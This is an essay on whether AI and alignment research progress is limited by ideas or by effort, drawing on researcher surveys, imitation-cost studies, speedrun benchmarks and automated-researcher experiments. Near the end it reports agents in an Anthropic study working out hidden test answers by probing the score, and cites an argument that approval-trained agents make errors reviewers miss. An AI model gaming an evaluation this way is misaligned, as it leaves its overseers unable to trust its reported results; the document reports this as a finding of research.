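The figures in the last column, where computing and algorithms rank highest, aren't directly comparable because the questions describe changes of different sizes. The hardware question makes computing four times as expensive as it really was, while the other questions halve something. Elasticities correct for this, if we treat progress as a quantity that can meaningfully halve. The answers then imply an elasticity of log 0.5 / log 0.25 = 0.5 for computing and log 0.7 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.51 for researcher effort, so the two are about equal. Data and funding come out at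 0.74 and algorithms at 1. These figures are rough, because the questionnaire let respondents define progress as they "naturally conceive of it".

Algorithms also differ from the other items in that research produces them. Respondents were invited to imagine "conceptual insights being half as frequent", without being told why they had become rarer. In the median answer, halving the insights would reduce progress by 50%, and halving the researchers would reduce it by only 30%. Respondents may have expected the remaining researchers to find well over half of the same insights. The five losses can add up to 210% because the inputs interact and funding pays for most of the others.

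Small differences between the medians deserve little weight. Every question offered 20% as an example answer, which may have pulled estimates down. Wording strongly affected answers elsewhere in the survey. Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a median answer of 40 years, but those asked for the probability of this happening within 40 years gave a median of 30%. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that only a small random group was asked which considerations had mattered to their answers on inputs, and they could skip the question. It is therefore hard to tell considered estimates from quick guesses.

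The answers describe the decade before 2016, when the transformer did not yet exist and training runs were tiny by later standards. They show what researchers believed at the time, but they are a poor guide to what limits AI now.

### What alignment researchers say they lack

In alignment, much of the evidence is individual testimony, and researchers disagree. Wen and colleagues say that the field is short of people, not directions. They are partly worried that well-specified problems take researchers' time away from vaguer, riskier work that depends on human judgement. They can see which directions go unexplored around them, so their testimony is good evidence that there are directions waiting for someone to pursue them.

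But a queue is weak evidence about what more staff would achieve. Suppose a laboratory always has a backlog of proposals and can test ten a year. Doubling the staff lets it test ten more. On average, that yields one extra success a year if each proposal has a 10% chance of working, but only one a century if the chance is one in a thousand. The laboratory would report a shortage of researchers in both cases. Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers give some evidence about how often proposals work on one well-specified problem, but the proposals in the queue may be different.

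Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks researchers are putting their effort into the wrong alignment problems. In *A central AI alignment problem* he writes that "nobody seems to be working on the hard bits", although he believes people could solve problems this difficult if they tried. He is referring to a problem he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to generalise very widely, while its alignment fails to keep up and many of its earlier safe properties break. In a follow-up, he reviews various research proposals to explain why he considers this problem neglected.

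He bases his testimony on his reading of other people's proposals and on a forecast about how AI will develop. If the forecast is right, hiring more people who choose problems the way current researchers do would help little, but persuading some researchers to change direction might help a lot. If it is wrong, much of the work he dismisses may be real progress. Either way, he is describing a shortage of attention to a known problem, which counting ideas or researchers would not reveal.

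Richard Ngo (2022), in *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, argues that "solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights". He wants anyone proposing an alignment technique to say which part is surprising or insightful enough to work even if alignment is difficult. He draws on cases from the history of science, such as Darwin and Einstein, so his argument depends on whether alignment resembles them.

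Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about AI systems built from many specialised services, replied that it doesn't. He wrote that alignment is an attempt to build something, and that engineers usually succeed by improving and combining many components. His examples were spaceflight and the progress of computers from vacuum tubes to tiny transistors, neither of which he thinks needed one special insight. This is a fair objection to treating physics and biology as the only precedents, but it doesn't settle which precedent fits. Aligning a system may first require understanding how it works, which is a scientific task.

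The alignment researcher Adam Shimi disputed Ngo's account of the history. He expected that most great discoveries depended on an early step that looked unpromising at the time, and that a rule of backing only compelling insights would have ruled out. He also suspected hindsight bias, because an insight looks most compelling to people who already know the finished theory. Ngo answered that he wasn't comparing mature theories with unfinished ones, since Darwin needed decades to develop his insight. But he welcomed the idea of productive mistakes, and said his main concern was to distinguish people who claim a possible solution from people who are pursuing the best lead they have. He also agreed with a commenter who hoped that ordinary engineering work would make the problem clearer and insights easier to find. On that view, effort creates the conditions for insight, so Ngo's position is closer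 to that of Wen and colleagues than his slogan suggests.

People who agree that alignment is hard can still disagree about what it needs. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that alignment could well be about as hard as the Apollo programme, and might even come close to P vs. NP, a famous open question about which problems computers can solve quickly. Apollo took a vast amount of organised engineering, whereas mathematicians have worked on P vs. NP for half a century and still don't know what approach would succeed. A funder would respond very differently to those two situations.

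Researchers may also disagree partly because they have different parts of the field in mind. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. Extra labour and computing power help much more where researchers can score results, because they can try many proposals and keep the best ones.

### Who answers, and what they mean by an idea

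Surveys reach only the people who stayed in a field. *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that the field selects researchers who work on easy problems, and that newcomers tend to drift away from hard ones. One of its invented characters, who wants to get AI systems to reveal what they know, realises that a system able to tamper with its sensors could make its own failures undetectable. According to the essay, people flinch from this sort of difficulty. If this is common, surveys will overstate the supply of ideas. Suppose 100 people enter a field, 60 find nothing promising and leave, and 36 of the remaining 40 say they need more staff. A survey of those 40 would find that 90% are short of staff, although most of the people who entered the field were short of ideas.

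Mansfield's sample has a similar gap. In the earlier data he cites, firms with fewer than 100 employees produced almost 60% of the innovations based on academic research, but about 20% of other innovations. He surveyed only major firms, so he probably missed many products that relied most on universities. Respondents can't easily correct for this kind of selection by describing their colleagues' views. In the 2016 AI survey, forecasts varied enormously, yet more than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher.

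Respondents may also favour answers that suit them. *Controlling for a thinker's big idea* compares intellectuals to sports fans who cheer for their own ideas, and recommends consulting many different thinkers. Wen and colleagues were building automated researchers, which are more valuable if human researchers are scarce. Soares thinks the field neglects the problem he considers central. Their testimony may still be true, but testimony that runs against a respondent's interest, such as the AlexNet team's tribute to somebody else's dataset, deserves more weight.

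Finally, people who say that a field has plenty of ideas, or too few, may mean different things by "idea". Wen and colleagues are counting directions that someone could start on now, while Ngo means an insight strong enough to make a solution plausible. A field can have hundreds of such directions and no such insight, so they could agree on every fact and still give opposite answers when asked whether alignment lacks ideas.

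A better questionnaire would leave the word out. Each researcher would estimate how many proposals they would test if they had the staff and how likely each one is to work, and say what they would do with another colleague or twice the computing power. They would answer before the results are known, because outcomes distort memory. Ngo's proposed norm would help because each project would have a dated statement of which part its authors thought was the insight.

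## The cost of repeating a result once the idea is known

Researchers can only estimate what their field would have achieved with more staff or better ideas, but they often have records of what a result cost. If another team later gets the same result by following a description of it, a historian can compare the two bills. The *replication ratio* is

$$R = \frac{\text{cost of repeating the result once its idea is known}}{\text{cost of first obtaining it}}$$

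The original team had to find out what to do and then do it, while the later team only had to do it. So if repetition is cheap, most of the original cost probably went into finding out what to do. Write S for what the original team spent on search, including failed attempts, and E for the cost of carrying out the version that worked. If the later team also pays E, then

$$R = \frac{E}{S + E}$$

and search made up 1 − R of the original cost.

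Suppose a laboratory spent $10 million on a result. Failed attempts cost $8 million, and the version that worked cost $2 million, of which $1.2 million was for computing and $0.8 million for labour. A team that repeated the work immediately would pay $2 million. The ratio of the repeat cost to the original cost is 0.2, and the historian correctly concludes that 80% of the original cost was search.

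Suppose the other team waits five years. Computing now costs a quarter as much and better software has halved the labour, so repetition costs $0.3 million plus $0.4 million. The ratio falls to 0.07, and a historian who ignored these changes would put search's share at 93%. The historian can correct for them by multiplying each part of the later cost by the factor by which it has fallen. That gives 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = $2 million, and the ratio returns to 0.2.

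This correction can be very large in AI. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes two estimates of how much easier it has become to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Hans Gundlach estimates that the cost has fallen about 75-fold, and Parker Whitfill estimates that training on the same hardware is 707 times faster. Retraining GPT-2 for a seventy-fifth of the original cost gives a ratio of 0.013, even if the original developers had no failed attempts.

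Correcting only for chip prices would miss much of this. Since 2024, volunteers have competed in the NanoGPT speedrun to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible on fixed hardware. According to *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, almost all of their algorithmic gains came from needing less computation, rather than from software that did the same computation faster. The original developers didn't have these methods, so a historian has to estimate what repetition would have cost without them. If the original team published its code, the later team also reuses some of the original team's labour, which lowers the ratio too.

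### Expensive searches without a rare insight

Even a correctly measured low ratio doesn't show that an advance needed a rare insight. The search may have been scaled effort, working through options that everybody already knew about.

For example, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two AI agents, Codex and Claude Code, worked for about two weeks on a version of the speedrun in which contestants try to reach a target in the fewest training steps, changing only the optimizer (the procedure that updates the network's parameters) and some related settings. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, and reached the target in 2,930 steps when the human record was 2,990.

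An average run therefore took about 1.4 chip-hours. Someone who knew the winning settings might need 30 runs, or 42 chip-hours, to rule out luck, which gives a replication ratio of 0.003. Nearly all the compute went to search, but the agents were mostly finding out which combination of known methods and settings worked best. When the company required every idea to pass a novelty check, the agents didn't improve on the baseline at all. Similarly, if the alignment methods found by Wen and colleagues' agents took little compute to repeat, that wouldn't show that the methods were hard to think of.

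The ratio also depends on how far back the count starts. Claude Code's best entry relied on Contra-Muon, an optimizer that a human contestant had published, and the 14,000 hours don't include the hours spent inventing it. Adding them would lower the ratio further, and this time the extra search would include some new ideas.

A high ratio can also mislead. If a researcher has a brilliant idea over lunch and the laboratory spends $2 million carrying it out, repeating the work would cost about as much as the original. The ratio is then nearly 1, although nobody would have spent the money without the idea. The ratio measures what people paid to find an idea, which may be very different from how long the field would have waited for someone else to have it.

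### What imitation costs companies

Companies copy each other's products often enough for economists to collect many such ratios. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) was the first study to do so. It covered 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated what it would cost to imitate the other 14.

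Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that imitation cost 0.65 times as much as the original innovation on average and took 0.70 times as long. The cost ratio varied widely between products. It was below 0.40 or above 0.90 for about half of them, and for about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation.

Mansfield and his co-authors counted everything needed to bring a new product to market, including factories, equipment and the start of manufacturing and marketing. Their average of 0.65 therefore doesn't show that about a third of the cost went into finding out what to do. Suppose an innovator spends $5 million on research and $5 million on a factory and marketing. An imitator who spends the same on the factory and marketing but only $1.5 million on research spends $6.5 million in total. The overall ratio is 0.65, but the ratio for research alone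 is 0.3. A historian comparing ideas with effort in research would want the ratio for research alone.

Patents raise the ratio regardless of the difficulty of the work. Imitators may have to invent a way around a patent, and Mansfield included this in their costs. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitating a product by 11%, and by about 30% for drugs. Removing an 11% increase would lower a ratio of 0.65 to 0.59.

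Mansfield also found that rivals were more likely to imitate a product within four years if imitation was relatively cheap. A historian who looks only at repeated results will therefore tend to find low ratios of imitation cost to innovation cost. The study partly avoided this selection bias by including products that nobody had imitated yet, though the innovators had to guess what their rivals would need to spend.

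### Know-how that nobody writes down

Some products cost at least as much to imitate as to develop, which is surprising because an imitator knows that the product works and can often take one apart. Mansfield attributes many of these cases to the innovator's superior know-how, meaning detailed technical knowledge gained from long experience with related products. Patents don't disclose this knowledge, and rivals can't easily get it elsewhere. He rules out the explanation that the imitations were better products.

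In the best-known example, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying in the early 1970s to build a TEA laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser. None of the scientists he spoke to had succeeded using published papers alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, and advice from a go-between who hadn't was not enough. One reason was that builders didn't always know which details of their own lasers mattered.

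Know-how can involve both ideas and effort. If the builder could have written down "keep this wire short", that is an idea the paper left out. If the builder has a skill that takes months of practice, every newcomer has to put in similar effort. Both make the result more expensive to repeat. In the $10 million example, a team that has to spend $3 million rediscovering missing details will pay $5 million instead of $2 million. The replication ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and a historian would conclude that search was half the original cost when it was really 80%. Anyone reporting a replication ratio should therefore say who repeated the work and what help they had.

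The Yale survey suggests that few firms can repeat an important innovation. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports the survey's results from 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of business. In the typical industry, managers thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major new product, and that six to ten could duplicate a typical new product.

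Levin and colleagues also asked what duplication would cost as a percentage of the innovator's research and development cost. The table shows how many of 127 industries had a median answer in each range.

| New product | Up to 50% | 51–75% | 76–100% | Over 100% | Not possible in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, unpatented | 67 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Typical, patented | 20 | 64 | 32 | 9 | 2 |
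| Major, unpatented | 18 | 58 | 40 | 7 | 4 |
| Major, patented | 5 | 17 | 63 | 30 | 12 |

These answers are broadly similar to Mansfield's average, which is slightly surprising because the Yale question compared imitation with research and development costs alone, and leaving out factories and marketing should have lowered the ratios. But the question also asked for the cost of duplicating a product well enough "to have a significant impact on the market", and some managers may have included manufacturing in the imitator's costs but not in the innovator's. The answers are also opinions about typical cases, while most of Mansfield's figures came from actual cases. Managers in the same industry disagreed so much about costs that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1% level.

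Major innovations were more expensive to copy, relative to their original cost, than typical ones, whether or not they had patents. If the money saved by copying were what the original company had spent on search, companies would have spent a smaller share on search when making major innovations, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that a major innovation leaves more for outsiders to work out again. Levin and colleagues give a similar explanation for guided missiles and some industrial machinery, which were expensive to copy even where patents gave little protection, presumably because the products were so complex.

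Unlike the laser builders, who needed personal contact, the managers rated conversations with a rival's employees lowest among seven ways of learning about its technology, at 3.6 on a seven-point scale. They rated independent research highest, at 4.8 for processes and 5.0 for products. Companies have good reason to stop their engineers from talking to competitors, so the low rating may show only that such conversations are hard to arrange.

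### Speedrunning with and without hints

Industrial records rarely show how much an imitator knew. Experimenters can control what an AI agent knows by giving it the same task with different descriptions of the solution. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) does this with 19 tasks based on the NanoGPT speedrun. Between June 2024 and May 2025, speedrun contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3 minutes in a series of 21 records. In each task, an agent starts with the code for one record and tries to match the speed of the next.

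The agent gets no hint, or one or more of three kinds: pseudocode (an outline of the program changes), a description in ordinary text, or a mini-paper about the improvement. Its score is the fraction of speedup recovered,

$$\text{FSR} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

where the three times are those of the starting record, the agent's program and the next human record. If the starting record took 10 minutes, the next took 8 and the agent's program takes 9.2, the agent has recovered 0.8 of the 2 minutes and scores 0.4. A program slower than the starting record gets a negative score.

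Zhao and colleagues tried four models, each with five ways of organising the agent's search, and allowed each run up to 20 hours. The table gives the range of average scores across the five search methods.

| Model | No hint | Pseudocode | Text | Mini-paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | up to 0.20 | 0.40–0.43 | 0.16–0.26 | 0.12–0.25 | 0.24–0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | up to 0.20 | 0.07–0.20 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.24–0.41 |
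| Gemini 2.5 Pro | up to 0.20 | 0.13–0.23 | 0.09–0.19 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.14–0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | up to 0.20 | 0.05–0.18 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.06–0.34 | 0.10–0.31 |

The difference between the scores with and without a hint measures how much that information helps a particular agent with a fixed budget. Pseudocode raised o3-mini's score by at least a fifth of the human speedup. Even with the pseudocode, the agent missed more than half of the speedup, so carrying out the idea was a large part of the problem. This comparison helps with the same question as a replication ratio, but it compares results for a similar budget instead of budgets for the same result.

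However, pseudocode shows how to arrange the program as well as giving the idea. Averaged over the five search methods, o3-mini scored 0.41 with pseudocode, 0.20 with text and 0.16 with the mini-paper, the format closest to what a scientist would read. Much of the benefit of pseudocode therefore seems to come from help with execution.

Hints can even make results worse. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that it wrote faulty code when it attempted complicated changes. *InnovatorBench* (2025), another test of agents on language-model research, reports a similar case. An agent given the true solution scored lower than it had with a simpler method and no hints. A small gain from a hint therefore doesn't show that the idea was unimportant.

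Errors also build up. When o3-mini had to start each task from its own previous program instead of the human one, it recovered about 60% of the speedup on its first task, about 20% on the next, and none by the third record.

The kind of idea the hints gave away also matters. METR classified all 77 speedrun records up to March 2026, when training took 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, the optimizer Muon. The benchmark covers roughly the period of those 20 records, so most of its hints gave agents an existing technique to try. The gain from a hint therefore comes mostly from choosing well from the literature, and a test based on later records,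 a third of which were inventions, might give a different result.

The benchmark can't show how much effort the original results took either, which a replication ratio requires. METR points out that the speedrun's history includes only attempts that worked, so it leaves out the effort contestants put into failures. Some models may also have seen the winning programs in their training data. An agent could then know the idea without a hint, which would make hints look less valuable than they are.

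### Replication tests in 2026

The four models in the speedrunning benchmark are now old, and newer agents do much better on some kinds of replication. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have nearly mastered CORE-Bench, a test in which an agent reruns the code that came with a paper. *RECLAIM* introduces a harder test, which takes 100 machine learning papers from a 2025 conference and has agents reproduce one specified numerical result from each on a fixed budget of computing time.

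The agents always had the paper, but the other materials depended on what its authors had released. Where the authors had released code, data and a trained model, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. The best rate fell to 27% where agents had to train the model themselves, and to 15% where they also had to write the code. Since the agents had the idea in every case, the decline suggests that the authors' code and trained models save a great deal of work and contain details missing from the papers. The missing materials may not explain all of the decline, because each group contained different papers, and researchers who publish their code may also describe their methods more clearly.

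More computing power would probably not have helped much, because failed attempts used only 29% of their budgets on average. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the rates may understate what the leading systems can do. Human researchers did better in an earlier project that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, reproducing 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code, but that project used different papers and standards.

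Know-how seems to be part of what the agents lack, and some of it can be taught. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour and a small share of one chip to recreate a paper's missing figure from the rest of its contents. They trained a fairly small model, Faraday, on 242 such tasks. Faraday directs GPT-5.5, which writes the code. On test tasks from other sciences, the two together scored 8% higher on average than GPT-5.5 alone.

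Both had the same paper, time limit and coding model, so the gain came from Faraday's decisions about what to ask for and how to fill the gaps. An AI judge scored the work, though human experts also preferred Faraday's in cases where the judge had rated it higher. If general research skill can make up for some of the details missing from a paper, the replication ratio will fall as replicators become more skilled, even though the original cost hasn't changed.

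Recent models have also improved on the speedrun without step-by-step hints from the experimenters. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models, some lasting up to eight days on eight H200 chips. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best result for Anthropic's Fable 5 as 2,726 steps to reach the target, about 200 fewer than Prime Intellect's agents had managed in May. These runs used the optimizer contest rather than the 19 tasks of Zhao and colleagues, and Prime Intellect did not compare different levels of hint. The low scores without hints in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what current agents can find for themselves, but the newer runs don't show how much a hint would help them.

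## Experiments that vary ideas and effort separately

The speedrunning benchmark varied how much an AI agent knew about a solution and kept its budget the same. Historians can't do this with people, because a scientist who knows an answer can't forget it and try again with less money. An AI agent can start the same problem many times with no memory of earlier attempts, so an experimenter can change its starting ideas, its budget or both.

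Thirty runs of one AI model are more like one researcher trying thirty times than like thirty researchers, so a result may hold only for that model. The model was also trained on much of the published literature, so an experimenter can easily give it more ideas but can't easily take any away.

### A two-by-two design

The simplest experiment that varies both inputs has four groups of runs. Half of the runs start with an idea and half don't, and within each half some get a small budget and others a large one. Write Y for a group's average result. The first subscript is 1 if the group had the idea, and the second is 1 if it had the large budget. The interaction is then

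$$I = (Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00})$$

This is how much more the idea adds with a large budget than with a small one. Here are three invented problems, with scores out of 100:

| Problem | No idea, small budget | Idea, small budget | No idea, large budget | Idea, large budget | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 15 | 20 | 60 | +35 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 45 | 47 | −28 |

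In problem A, the idea adds 10 points whatever the budget. In problem B, the idea opens a direction that takes a lot of work, so neither the idea nor the effort achieves much alone. In problem C, the idea is a shortcut, and agents with a large budget find something nearly as good without it. A historian usually sees only the group that had both the idea and the large budget, so can't tell these cases apart.

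Luck affects every run, which makes interactions hard to measure. If the groups are equally large and equally variable, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the idea's average effect, so measuring the interaction as precisely takes four times as many runs. Researchers have mostly varied one input at a time.

### Carrying out other people's ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) varied the ideas and tried to keep the effort the same. In the study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea about language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each, and could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

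Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the averages were 3.4 and 4.0. Scores for the AI ideas clearly fell more, but the final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. People also spent more time on the human ideas, about 113 hours on each compared with 94 on each AI idea.

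Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so the scores are a poor guide to the quality of AI ideas now. The scores from before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly correlated, even though experts gave both. That finding is more useful, and if it holds for research in general, it is another reason not to infer from a long queue of proposals that a field has plenty of good ideas.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automated the execution as well. AI models proposed ways to train a small language model faster or to make one better at mathematics, and AI models then wrote and ran the code. Whether an idea ran successfully depended heavily on which model wrote the code. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when Claude implemented them, but only 42% of the same ideas did when GPT-5 implemented them.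 An experimenter who used only GPT-5 would underrate those ideas.

They also compared two ways of spending the same effort on the training-speed task. In one, GPT-5 proposed up to 240 ideas without seeing any results. In the other, it proposed three batches of 80 and saw the earlier results before each new batch. The batched approach did better from the second batch onwards, so some of the effort spent testing ideas also improved later ideas.

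More effort helped some models more than others. Over ten rounds of search, Claude 4.5 Opus kept improving, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet tended to stop improving early. The best mathematics result, 69.4% accuracy, up from 48.0%, came in an early round and depended heavily on careful tuning of settings. It was slightly better than the best student's result in a Stanford class that had worked on the same problem. On the other task, the search cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but human speedrunners had already reached 2.1 minutes. Si and colleagues didn't test whether the methods would work on larger models or other data.

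### The weak-to-strong study

In the main task that Wen and colleagues set their agents, a strong model has to learn from a weaker model's often mistaken judgements of which of two chat replies is better. This imitates the situation of people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the *performance gap recovered*,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S - W}{C - W}$$

where W is the weak model's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and S is its accuracy when it has only the weak model's labels to learn from. If W is 60% and C is 80%, a strong model that reaches 64.6% scores 0.23 and one that reaches 79.4% scores 0.97.

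Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. The nine agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.97 within five days. This comparison doesn't separate ideas from effort, because the agents had more of both. Working eight hours a day for a week, two people would have put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones.

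The comparison between teams with and without assigned directions is more informative, since both had nine agents. The agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own predictions, which may be why they did worse. The directions may therefore have helped more through their variety than their content, and nine other directions might have worked just as well. There was also only one team of each kind, and teammates shared their findings, so the sample is closer to two independent runs than to eighteen.

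The assigned directions were deliberately vague, and more detailed guidance seems to have made things worse. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance during development, progress was much slower. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and agents that committed to them wasted computing power they would otherwise have redirected after early bad results. The pool was also heavily skewed towards a few approaches. These were development runs, not full experiments, but the results fit the finding that people are bad at judging untested ideas.

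The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, though another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. Anthropic's production test on Claude Sonnet 4 used neither of the top-scoring methods. It used one that had scored 0.78 on small models, which estimates how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be wrong. This method gave no clear gain in production, where the stronger model's own preferences between replies were too slight to correct many labels. Nobody has reported whether the method that scored 0.97 would do better.

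### Starting from a human idea

A later study at Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested human ideas more directly. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a *jailbreak*. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a team could work for up to 48 hours.

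Several benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. For example, a method that closed 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of the gaps on three benchmarks would have an overall score of 0.27, the cube root of 0.02. If it made no progress on the third, its overall score would be zero. A method also scored zero if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

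Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the researchers could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An hour of an agent's work cost about $4, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

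Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero, which can easily happen when one weak benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods. If 150 equally good methods got scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high.

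A second experiment comes closer to the two-by-two design. Chen and colleagues gave agents one human idea in each of 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. Agents with a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, and could then change it or abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two kinds of run reached similar scores.

They also compared three kinds of team on jailbreaks, with seven teams of each kind. Teams had either no human idea, one human idea shared by all five agents, or a different human idea for each agent. The teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead, but the average scores stayed within one another's margins of error throughout, so the human ideas gave no clear advantage with either few attempts or many.

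The experiment tested only whether it helps for a person to choose the starting point, so it doesn't show that human ideas are worthless. Every team began with a survey of the published literature, which gave them plenty of human ideas. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. Other researchers had already published this approach and tried it on the same small model, so agents who could read about it gained little from being told it.

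When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. This is a better test of the value of ideas, but each condition had only one run, so the difference could easily be luck. The test may also understate that value, because Claude remembers much of the literature anyway.

### Does variety help?

To measure the variety of the agents' ideas, Chen and colleagues sorted methods into families and calculated the entropy,

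$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where pᵢ is the share of recent methods in family i. Eight equally common families give 3 bits, and one family alone gives 0. The jailbreak teams with five different human ideas began at 1.9 bits, and those with one shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the search, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, which is what you get if 92% of methods belong to one family and 8% to another.

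Across the ten failures, variety stayed flat or fell slightly while scores rose. This is a reason not to assume that assigned directions will help on other problems as they seemed to on the weak-to-strong problem, though it doesn't show that variety is useless, because agents converge once they find something that works. The jailbreak comparison deserves more weight, at least for problems with a large published literature, because it had seven teams of each kind instead of one.

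To require originality, two further runs accepted a proposal only if an AI judge found it surprising enough. The resulting methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an audit in which an AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. The more original method was much safer on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy.

### Research questions without a score

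The agents in these studies could always find out how well they were doing, but those in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) could not. They were given the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use and a separate allowance for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

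The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' ideas were also reasonable, since the original authors said the hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. The agents finished with more than half of their money for model use unspent.

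The agents lacked judgement about which ideas deserved a proper test. They tried their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got poor results and gave up on them within ten hours. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. A bigger budget or a list of hypotheses would probably not have helped much. An experimenter could test this by adding a third factor, such as a researcher who tells some of the agents when to persist.

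Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own preferred approaches and knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues got similar failures when they repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, and they plan to try newer models. Their main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that beat the human proposals on alignment benchmarks, so a weaker model can't explain the difference in results. The agents' setup also differed, but the lack of a score seems to be an important part of the explanation.

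### The limit to measurable problems

This matters especially for alignment. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where people can check success, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may reasonably disagree. Research on AI capabilities has many crisp tasks, because developers can train a model, test it and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm once deployed, but they can't safely deploy it to find out. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results mean.

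Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are systematically wrong about some of these judgements, and that agents trained to win human approval will make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice. If so, an experiment that uses reviewers' scores to compare the effects of ideas and effort can give the wrong answer, because extra effort might raise the scores without improving the research. Repeating the experiment would reduce the effect of luck, but not an error that every reviewer shares.

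The Anthropic studies contain milder versions of this problem. When one team tried to improve results on only one benchmark for resisting malicious instructions hidden in data, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%. Some of the agents in the weak-to-strong study worked out correct test answers by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, which none of the researchers had predicted.

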